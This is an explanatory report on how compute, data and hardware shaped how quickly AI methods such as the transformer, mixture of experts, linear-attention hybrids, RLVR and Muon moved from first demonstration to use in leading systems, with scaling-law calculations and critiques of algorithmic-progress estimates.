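# How compute and data requirements affect the speed of deploying new AI methods

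## What separates the discovery of an AI method from its deployment?

The deployment delay of an AI method is the time between its first demonstration, in public or inside a company, and its use in a leading system. It has ranged from weeks to decades. Part of the delay occurs because people have to notice an idea, believe in it and write software for it. Another part occurs because the benefits of many methods become clear only after training with large amounts of computing power and data.

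Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. If someone finds a better design, the resources it needs will help determine how long it takes to get from the first small demonstration to the first powerful system.

### From toy result to wide use

A method usually begins with a small network that does well on a simplified problem older methods handle badly. Once enough researchers with access to chips decide that the result matters, engineers test the method on increasingly large models. If the gains persist, they commit to a full training run, the long computation that produces a finished model. The company's own staff often use the model before it becomes a product, and wide use sometimes comes years after that.

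Many methods stall after discovery because they don't gain recognition. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might copy the brain's way of learning, mentions probabilistic programming, a technique for writing statistical models as code. It beats a few benchmarks and has some niche commercial uses, but most of the field ignores it. Byrnes adds that, because of language models, a rival method will now struggle to attract attention or money until it does something they can't.

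DeepMind's language model Chinchilla is a good example of the middle stages. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They then tested their answer with one large training run. The resulting model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that used the same amount of compute.

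A finished model still has to be turned into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* adds a stage for early adoption, with language models as the method, an AI code editor as the product, and individuals building simple apps as the early adopters. Changes in organizations and laws can take far longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. More compute or data would do little to shorten that kind of delay.

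### Why the delay is hard to date

Because old ideas can be revived, the measured delay between discovery and deployment depends on the starting date chosen. Researchers described mixture of experts in 1991. This network design uses only some of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each piece of input. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues still listed it among the promising alternatives to the standard transformer, citing a version with 1.7 trillion parameters. The delay is about thirty years if counted from 1991, but a few years at most if counted from the first transformers with this design. Both counts are defensible, and they suggest very different estimates of how long inadequate hardware delayed the method.

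Company secrecy makes it hard to date both a method's discovery and its deployment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Byrnes beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, says that recent algorithmic progress in language models is substantially proprietary and that the size and nature of the gains since GPT-3 are poorly understood. The delay looks shorter than it was if a company hides its first demonstration of a method, and longer if it hides internal use. Outsiders can only guess how much to correct for this. Denain and Wu (2026), for example, had to assume a lag of one quarter between a company's spending on computing and the release of the models it paid for in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

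A method can also be released long before it is widely used. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their first release, and use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. By the definition above, the deployment delay had ended long before that, when the method first reached a leading system.

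### Compute, tokens and loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step. A language model reads text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which researchers count in FLOP.

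A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as these quantities grow. The version that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has become a standard reference:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many completed runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the size term and adding tokens shrinks only the data term, so a huge model trained on too little text has a higher loss than it needs to.

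Compute links the two quantities through a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the procedure used to fit the original constants for predicting loss had stopped too early. Their own fit, to data they reconstructed from a published chart, gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, Chinchilla's size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075, for a predicted loss of 1.974. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.050, but its data term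 is larger, at 0.132, and its predicted loss is 2.000.

Under the same formula, models improve slowly as compute increases. If a developer uses ten times Chinchilla's compute and divides the increase evenly, with about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, the sum of the size and data terms falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104.

Developers took a while to find the right balance between model size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) advised spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Many of the large models that followed trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Two years later, another paper put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. This improvement needed no new network design, so a method can be delayed by the lack of the right experiment as well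 as by hardware. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because small models cost less to run.

### Where compute and data enter

The need for both inputs changes along the path, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Compute | Data |
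|---|---|---|
| Toy result | Minutes to hours on a few chips | Small or artificial datasets |
| Recognition | Little, mostly for repeating the result | Public benchmarks |
| Tests at growing scale | Many runs, often most of the research budget | Up to hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Full training run | One very large run on many chips at once | Trillions of tokens |
| Internal use | Chips to run the model | Staff feedback, records of failures |
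| Product | Further training, chips to serve customers | Human ratings, tasks with checkable answers |
| Wide use | Grows with the number of users | Each customer's own records |

A FLOP count can be converted into computing time. Denain and Wu assume a chip, Nvidia's H800, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, of which training typically achieves 15% to 35%. At 25%, an experiment of 10¹⁸ FLOP takes one chip a little over an hour. A run the size of Chinchilla's takes about 660,000 chip-hours, or four weeks on a thousand chips, and costs around $1.3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 34 times as much. A company that already has the chips can therefore finish the computation for even a large run in weeks or months, so when a method takes years to arrive, most of that time is spent on other things.

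Developing an AI model takes compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of that. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending. The estimates cover only three companies, but the training compute of a finished model clearly understates the compute its developer needed to produce it.

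Expensive testing can also make companies cautious. The research group Epoch AI suggests that leading labs may prefer proven methods because a failed run costs them much more, while labs with fewer chips have more reason to risk trying methods that save compute. If that's right, the companies best able to scale a new method could be the most reluctant to adopt it.

Data is harder to buy in bulk than chip time, and its quality matters as well as its quantity. Epoch AI argues in another analysis that much of the progress researchers have credited to better algorithms may come from better data, such as filtered web text and synthetic examples aimed at particular skills. If so, preparing data is a separate source of delay, which D doesn't capture because it only counts tokens.

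### Refinements and new paradigms

A paradigm is a basic way of building and training AI, such as large transformers trained on text. A refinement improves something within a paradigm. One example is rotary embeddings, which give a transformer information about word order. Language modeling changed paradigms when it moved from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, to transformers.

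AI methods differ a good deal in how much compute they save. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Most single changes gained less than a factor of 2, and all the changes together gained less than a factor of 10. They estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gained a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and that this advantage grew with scale.

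How much a developer can reuse matters at least as much to the deployment delay. A refinement usually works with existing software, data and chips, and developers can still use the old version's scaling law to predict the new version's performance fairly well. A new paradigm may need different software and a different kind of data, and its developers have to measure its scaling law from scratch. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, have features of both. This method, the basis of reasoning models, trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check. It added a new training stage that needed its own compute, but it started from transformers that companies had already trained on text.

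### Two views of the transformer's successor

The scaling law of a future AI paradigm can't be measured yet, and expectations about it differ enormously. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt expects a new paradigm to work first with massive amounts of compute, because crude versions of a method come before efficient ones and extra chips can make up for the inefficiency. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) on a gaming chip.

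Byrnes expects a successor that learns as the brain does and needs very little compute, perhaps a single consumer gaming chip to train a human-level system. He considers the curves relating compute to performance in transformers irrelevant to such a method. He thinks it could reach superintelligence while its developers were still testing it, before they had used it much even inside their own company.

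## How long did earlier methods take to reach use?

Six well-documented methods took anywhere from a few months to several decades to get from first demonstration to major use. The delay had little to do with how much more compute each needed at full size. Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training, went from a hobbyist speed contest to a trillion-parameter model in nine months, even though the compute involved grew about a millionfold. The transformer took more than two years to reach Google Search, though the compute grew only about 23-fold.

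### Neural translation and the transformer

Neural networks took over machine translation before the transformer existed. In 2014 Google researchers showed that one network could read a sentence and a second could write its translation. Slides from an invited talk at IWSLT (2017), a translation workshop, describe the result as the best yet from English to French, but the system needed custom software and very long training. It also translated long sentences badly, because the whole sentence had to fit into a single internal state. Attention, which gives the writing network access to every position in the original sentence, removed that problem the same year.

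Google brought neural translation into its products on 27 September 2016 with a system called GNMT, announced that day in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016). Google Translate had launched ten years earlier with a method that translated phrase by phrase. Baidu started using a neural system in 2015, and Systran moved to one in 2016, so the short delay before use doesn't seem to have been unique to Google.

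GNMT was a recurrent network, meaning that it processed words one at a time, in order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention but dropped recurrence. Training the larger version took three and a half days on eight chips and used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It scored 41.8 for English-to-French translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. GNMT scored 39.9 with six times the compute. The transformer's training data was a standard public set of 36 million sentence pairs, so neither training compute nor data was an obstacle to using it for translation.

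Google Translate took three years to adopt the transformer, and then used it for only half of its translation model. The delay was partly due to doubt about whether the new design was better. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), also from Google, found that a recurrent network could beat the transformer if it was trained with newer techniques. The computation needed to run the model mattered too. Caswell and Liang (2020), in *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, explain that Google combined a transformer for reading the sentence with a recurrent network for writing the translation. Most of the quality gain came from the reading half, and the recurrent writer was much faster.

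The transformer reached Google Search sooner. In 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that first learns from large amounts of general text and is then adapted to a particular task. Training the larger published version took 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Google began using BERT in Search on 25 October 2019, 28 months after the transformer paper, according to *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results* (Abril, 2019). BERT affected about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. At this point, hardware mattered more for answering queries than for training. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* explains that some BERT models pushed traditional hardware to its limits, so the company used its own AI chips to serve search results for the first time.

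ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost five and a half years after the transformer paper. Growth in compute probably explains much more of this delay. Training GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT's model, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 14,000 times as much as the original transformer. The eight-chip machine from 2017 would have needed about 130 years to do it. Compute doesn't explain the whole delay, though, because OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the release. Turning that model into ChatGPT required extra training on a new kind of data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies by quality.

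### Mixture of experts

In a modern mixture of experts, a small routing network scores the experts (blocks of parameters) for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A model can therefore have many more parameters without needing much more compute per token.

Expert models were not originally designed to save compute. In the 1991 version, each expert was an entire network, and the system blended their answers (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022, *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*). A 2013 version put experts inside a larger network but still ran all of them on every input.

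In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) made the selective version work with up to 137 billion parameters. They also explained why earlier attempts at running only part of a network had disappointed. AI chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching between alternatives, and they need large batches of work to run efficiently. If each token uses 4 of 4,096 experts, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert only one token on average. Sending data between chips was another bottleneck. Earlier researchers had also used at most 600,000 labelled images, far too few to train billions of parameters. Shazeer and colleagues used a collection of 829 million words. Of the models they trained on it, the one that used the most compute took 47 hours on 32 chips, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

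So this method had to wait for chips and data, and then a competing method delayed it again. Five months later the transformer, which Shazeer also worked on, beat the mixture-of-experts translation model with a fifth of the compute, and most researchers turned to the transformer. Interest in mixture-of-experts returned in 2020 and 2021, when Google's GShard and Switch Transformer put experts inside transformers. Switch models trained four to seven times faster than ordinary models on the same chips. However, Fedus and colleagues report that a version with 1.6 trillion parameters learned efficiently from general text but did poorly when they adapted it to tasks involving reasoning.

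The savings may also have been too small to justify the effort of switching. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that mixture of experts improves training efficiency two- or threefold. A company that was already buying more chips each year could get the same benefit by waiting a little.

Mixture-of-experts models came into general use around 2025. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* reports that over 60% of that year's open-source releases used the design, as did nearly all leading models since early 2025. NVIDIA was promoting hardware for these models, and companies publish few details about their closed models, but data on open models supports the claim. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of language model designs, lists dozens of models from 2026, and every one with more than 100 billion parameters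 uses mixture of experts. Among them is Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Trinity Large's training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Designs that replace most of the attention

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and linear attention avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary and updating it with each new token. Mamba, a state-space design from December 2023, made the approach competitive with transformers in language modeling. Its largest version had 2.8 billion parameters, and training it on 300 billion tokens took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

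A fixed-size summary loses details, so the large models that followed were hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in a 456-billion-parameter model in January 2025, then returned to full attention that autumn with M2. After that release, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* still described the largest and most capable open models as using versions of the original attention mechanism.

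That changed in 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists Qwen 3.5 among the February releases. The model uses linear attention in 45 of its 60 layers, a layout Alibaba had previously tried in a side project. If Qwen 3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen 3 was, its training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA followed in June with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

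The main attraction of hybrids is that they use less memory. According to Raschka, Nemotron 3 Ultra stores 12 kibibytes for each token it has read, while MiniMax M2.5, a 230-billion-parameter model with full attention throughout, stores 248. For a text of about 200,000 tokens, that's roughly 2 gigabytes against 46. The savings matter much more now that companies run models as agents on long tasks, which may explain some of the delay. It isn't clear that hybrids will become standard, because other developers have found different ways to save memory. DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, compresses its attention instead of replacing it.

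### Reasoning models and Muon

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 and released a preview to subscribers the same day. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe with R1 in January 2025. Google, Anthropic and xAI all had reasoning models by mid-2025. One participant in a LessWrong discussion with Byrnes wrote that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became central to training every frontier model during 2025. This is a forum comment, not a survey, but it is consistent with these releases.

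RLVR could spread so quickly because most of the training it needed had already been done. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for R1's additional training, compared with about 2.8 million for the model it started from. At typical training efficiency, the additional training comes to around 10²³ FLOP. But RLVR does little for a weak starting model, because a model that never solves a problem produces no correct answers to reward. RLVR's short delay doesn't include the years of spending on pretraining that it depended on.

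Muon is a much smaller change. It replaces the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each parameter at each step. It evens out the updates to each block of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate. In October 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan used it to set a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model had 124 million parameters and trained on roughly 3 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Moonshot AI then tried Muon on a 16-billion-parameter model, where it had to adjust the size of the updates, and went on to use it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that size some attention scores grew uncontrollably, and Moonshot had to add another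 correction.

Muon hasn't replaced all other optimizers. A research model from November 2026 in Raschka's gallery was trained with AdamH, a variant of Adam, the optimizer used for the first transformers.

### Do methods that reuse existing models spread fastest?

| Method | First demonstration | Compute (FLOP) | Major use | Compute (FLOP) | Delay | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
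| Neural translation | 2014 | Not available | Google Translate, September 2016 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | About 2 years | Long sentences, slow training |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Google Search, October 2019 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ (BERT) | 2 years 4 months | Chips to serve users, doubts about its advantage |
| | | | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 5 years 5 months | Training compute, conversation data |
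| Mixture of experts | 1991, revived in 2017 | 8 × 10¹⁸ (2017) | Most leading models, 2025 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ (Trinity Large) | 34 years, or 8 from the revival | Chips, data, then competition from the transformer |
| Linear-attention hybrids | December 2023 (Mamba) | 5 × 10²¹ | MiniMax, January 2025; Qwen 3.5, February 2026 | About 3.7 × 10²⁴ (Qwen 3.5, assumed tokens) | 1 to 2 years | Loss of detail, limited need for long texts |
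| RLVR | September 2024 (o1) | Undisclosed | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025; most leading models by late 2025 | About 10²³, beyond pretraining | None in public; about 1 year to general use | Strong pretrained models |
| Muon | October 2024 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 months | Instability at large scale |

RLVR and Muon fit the idea well, since RLVR reused whole models and Muon reused everything except the optimizer. Mixture of experts fits badly. From 2020 onward it ran on the same chips and only required developers to swap one kind of layer in a transformer, but it took about five more years to become standard because the chips ran it poorly. Even in 2025, NVIDIA describes communication slowing down on its H200 systems once a model's experts are spread over more than eight chips. Compatibility with existing hardware doesn't shorten the delay much if the hardware runs the method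 far below its full speed.

Neural translation is an exception in the other direction, because it reached use quickly even though it required a new system. Google replaced its old system in about two years, slightly less time than the transformer took to reach Search. The gain was large and Google's translation service already had a huge number of users, which may have made up for the extra work.

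It's also hard to tell whether RLVR and Muon spread quickly because they reused so much or because any good method would have spread quickly in 2025. They are the most recent methods in the table, and by 2025 AI companies had much more money and many more chips. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier for H800 chips, a run the size of Kimi K2's takes about ten weeks on 2,000 of them, so a company with such a cluster could try a promising method at full scale without building anything. The hybrids give some evidence that reuse mattered, since they come from the same period and use the same chips, but change more of the model than Muon does and took longer. This evidence is weak, because the comparison involves only two methods and the hybrids' advantage depends on how much people need long texts.

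Compute requirements can also delay a method's first demonstration, and the table doesn't capture that delay. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives this as one reason developers didn't correct the balance between model size and training data until 2022. The imbalance cost little until training runs became very large, and finding it meant paying for many large runs.

### Methods missing from the table

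The table includes only methods that succeeded, which makes the delays look shorter and more predictable than they are. Suppose ten promising methods appear in the same year, and only three are in use within five years, one after two years, one after three and one after four. The average delay among the successes is three years, but a method picked at random from the original ten would have had only a 30% chance of being in use within five.

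xLSTM is an example of a method that is still waiting. It's a modernized LSTM whose costs, like Mamba's, grow in proportion to the length of the text. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with transformers over 672 training runs, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. On this evidence it looked at least as promising as several methods in the table did at a similar stage. Yet none of the 2026 models in Raschka's gallery uses it. The largest xLSTM in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the transformers it beat followed the design of Llama 2, from 2023, without mixture of experts or newer forms of attention. Developers may have good reasons to pass it over, or they may simply not have tried it at full size.

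The starting dates also depend on hindsight. In the LessWrong discussion with Byrnes, one commenter compares a current problem to the transformer, which was "solved" 20 years before the paper in the sense that the ingredients already existed. By that standard, nearly every method took decades to reach use. Researchers were also using a form of RLVR well before o1, rewarding models for writing programs that passed tests.

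Looped transformers, which run some of their layers more than once with the same parameters, raise the same problem as mixture of experts. The delay is four months if counted between the 2026 examples in Raschka's gallery, which go from a 4-billion-parameter model in July to GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion, in November. It is eight years if counted from 2018, when Google researchers published a looped design called the Universal Transformer. If the 2026 models had failed, few people would now be measuring a delay from either date.

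Secrecy also distorts the table. OpenAI had clearly been working on o1 before it showed it to the public, so RLVR's true delay is longer than zero. The dates for hybrids come only from models with public designs, so a closed laboratory could have used one earlier.

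## Does a new method's advantage grow with scale?

Most refinements keep about the same advantage over the old method however much compute a developer uses. For a few of the biggest changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the advantage seems to have grown with scale. This affects the deployment delay, because such a method may offer little when researchers first test it but save most of the compute needed for training once budgets have grown.

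There is reasonably good evidence that some new methods' advantages grow with scale. How fast they grow is much less clear, because the most detailed estimates come from models less than 1/2,000 the size of Chinchilla.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), because a single number would not show whether the gain changes with scale. By definition, the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 10 when C is 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one.

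When developers balance model size and data well, the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) falls roughly as a power of compute. Let it be aC^−α for the old method and bC^−β for the new one. The constants a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how steeply it falls. On a chart with logarithmic axes both curves are straight lines, so researchers often call the exponents slopes. The two methods perform equally well when

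b × (C/f)^−β = a × C^−α

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows with compute, which makes the method a scale-dependent improvement.

Suppose α/β is 0.8. The gain then grows as C^0.2, so it rises by a factor of about 1.58 with each tenfold increase in compute, and by about 16 from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would cut it by a factor of 32 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A method that needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP would look like a failure at that scale, but it would match the old method at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and need an eighth as much compute at 10²⁴ FLOP.

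A method's advantage can also shrink with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a paper on filtering low-quality text out of training data. Filtering helped small training runs, but it helped less as compute increased, and with enough compute it was best not to filter.

### Comparing LSTMs with transformers

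Gundlach and colleagues measured the slopes of both designs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, in passages of 128 tokens. They tuned each design's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. They also built a "retro" transformer that resembles the 2017 original by reversing four later refinements, including rotary embeddings.

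| Design | Slope | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both targets are easy by current standards. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 0.5%, and 4.4 means about 1.2%. Extending the two lines to the compute budgets of 2017 gives the gain of about 77 times.

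With the slopes and coefficients for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the formula gives f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9, slightly more than in the worked example.

The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same slope. Taken at face value, the small difference would raise the gain by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as negligible. They also found almost no difference in slope between transformers trained with two different optimizers.

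The four refinements in the modern transformer gave a measured combined gain of a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their individual gains predicts 3.55. This is probably because the parts of a modern design work better together, so replacing one with its older version does more harm than it would in an older design. Multiplying gains from separate papers is therefore a risky way to estimate total progress.

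### Correcting the balance of parameters and tokens

A method's advantage can also grow when the network itself doesn't change. Kaplan scaling, the 2020 advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, put developers at a greater disadvantage as their compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this disadvantage, assuming the original Chinchilla formula is correct. Their equations give the following values.

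| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan scaling | Tokens under Kaplan scaling | Tokens per parameter | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 21 billion | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.34 | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the old advice on model size is almost right, so correcting it gains nothing. At 10²³ FLOP, following it produces a huge model trained on about one token for every three parameters, so most of the additional compute has little effect.

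Real developers probably wasted less than this, because few followed the advice exactly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, note that GPT-3 used about 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM used 1.44. They estimate that the correction produced a gain of 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of PaLM. The equations behind the table give about 26 times at PaLM's compute. The gain grows with scale in both calculations, but the two results for PaLM differ by more than a factor of six.

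### Adding up a decade of progress

Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly language model training had improved overall. They fitted a scaling law, in which parameters and data become more effective each year, to more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total efficiency gain would be about 22,000-fold. However, they warn that their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that some improvements may do little for small models.

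Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this total by combining the gains from individual changes. At small scale they could account for less than a factor of 100, even with generous estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. They then extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023, and got a factor of 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
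|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. With compute held at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of progress might have yielded a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 from hardware that doubled in performance every two years.

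The total depends on which model's compute budget the calculation starts from. The published slopes imply that a retro transformer needs about 1/230 of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the compute to match a retro transformer trained with that same amount. The ratios differ because the gap between the lines widens as compute grows, and the LSTM in the second comparison uses far more compute. The figures of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, so the reconstruction evidently starts from the transformer's budget, which gives a much larger total than starting from the LSTM's.

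Gundlach and colleagues compare their gain of 77 with a factor of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The factor of 61 they mention comes from an older comparison of translation systems. Their method would also have been poor at detecting a gain that grows with scale, because they assume that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale. As a result, their estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

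### Why the reference method matters

If a new method's gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same design but 4.1 times as much compute each time, which is roughly how fast the compute budgets of notable models have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. They put the gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, at a constant factor of 2, so that comparison shows no progress from year to year.

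The 63% comes entirely from applying more compute to an existing idea. An LSTM gains less from each increase in compute, so it falls further behind every year even if researchers discover nothing new. Under these assumptions, progress would stop once compute stopped growing, but a forecaster who treated the 63% as the rate of invention would expect it to continue.

The measured advantage of new methods can also depend on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved in less than a month. Methods that mainly help the best models have little effect on comparisons at a level older models can already reach.

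### How reliable are the measured slopes?

Applying the LSTM comparison to the budgets of 2023 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, from the largest LSTM run's roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP (estimated by the 6ND rule) to 1.3 × 10²². Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the study for extrapolating this far, and adds that the rate at which the gain grows might change with scale.

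The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The paper's abstract for a 2026 conference gave a total of 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The share from scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90% in both versions, so that conclusion seems more reliable than any particular total.

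Most of the doubt concerns the LSTM. The transformer's slope of 0.093 agrees with another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106, but little has been published on how to scale LSTMs well. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer, after finding that two layers did worse at every size they tried. They also traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time when training the LSTM, which may have stopped the larger ones from making full use of context. Better settings could raise the LSTM's slope, and even a small rise would remove much of the extrapolated gain. But the comparison could also understate the transformer's advantage, because passages of 128 tokens were too short to show much of its strength with long texts.

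The experiments left out improvements in training data, which may have mattered more than model changes at small scale. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the gains from 2019 to 2025 at 12.0× for data and 3.7× for models at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The 22,000-fold estimate is uncertain too, so rough agreement with it is not confirmation. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Epoch AI now accepts that a bias in the data might mean progress was as much as nine times slower. Several mistaken assumptions could also produce a total in the thousands.

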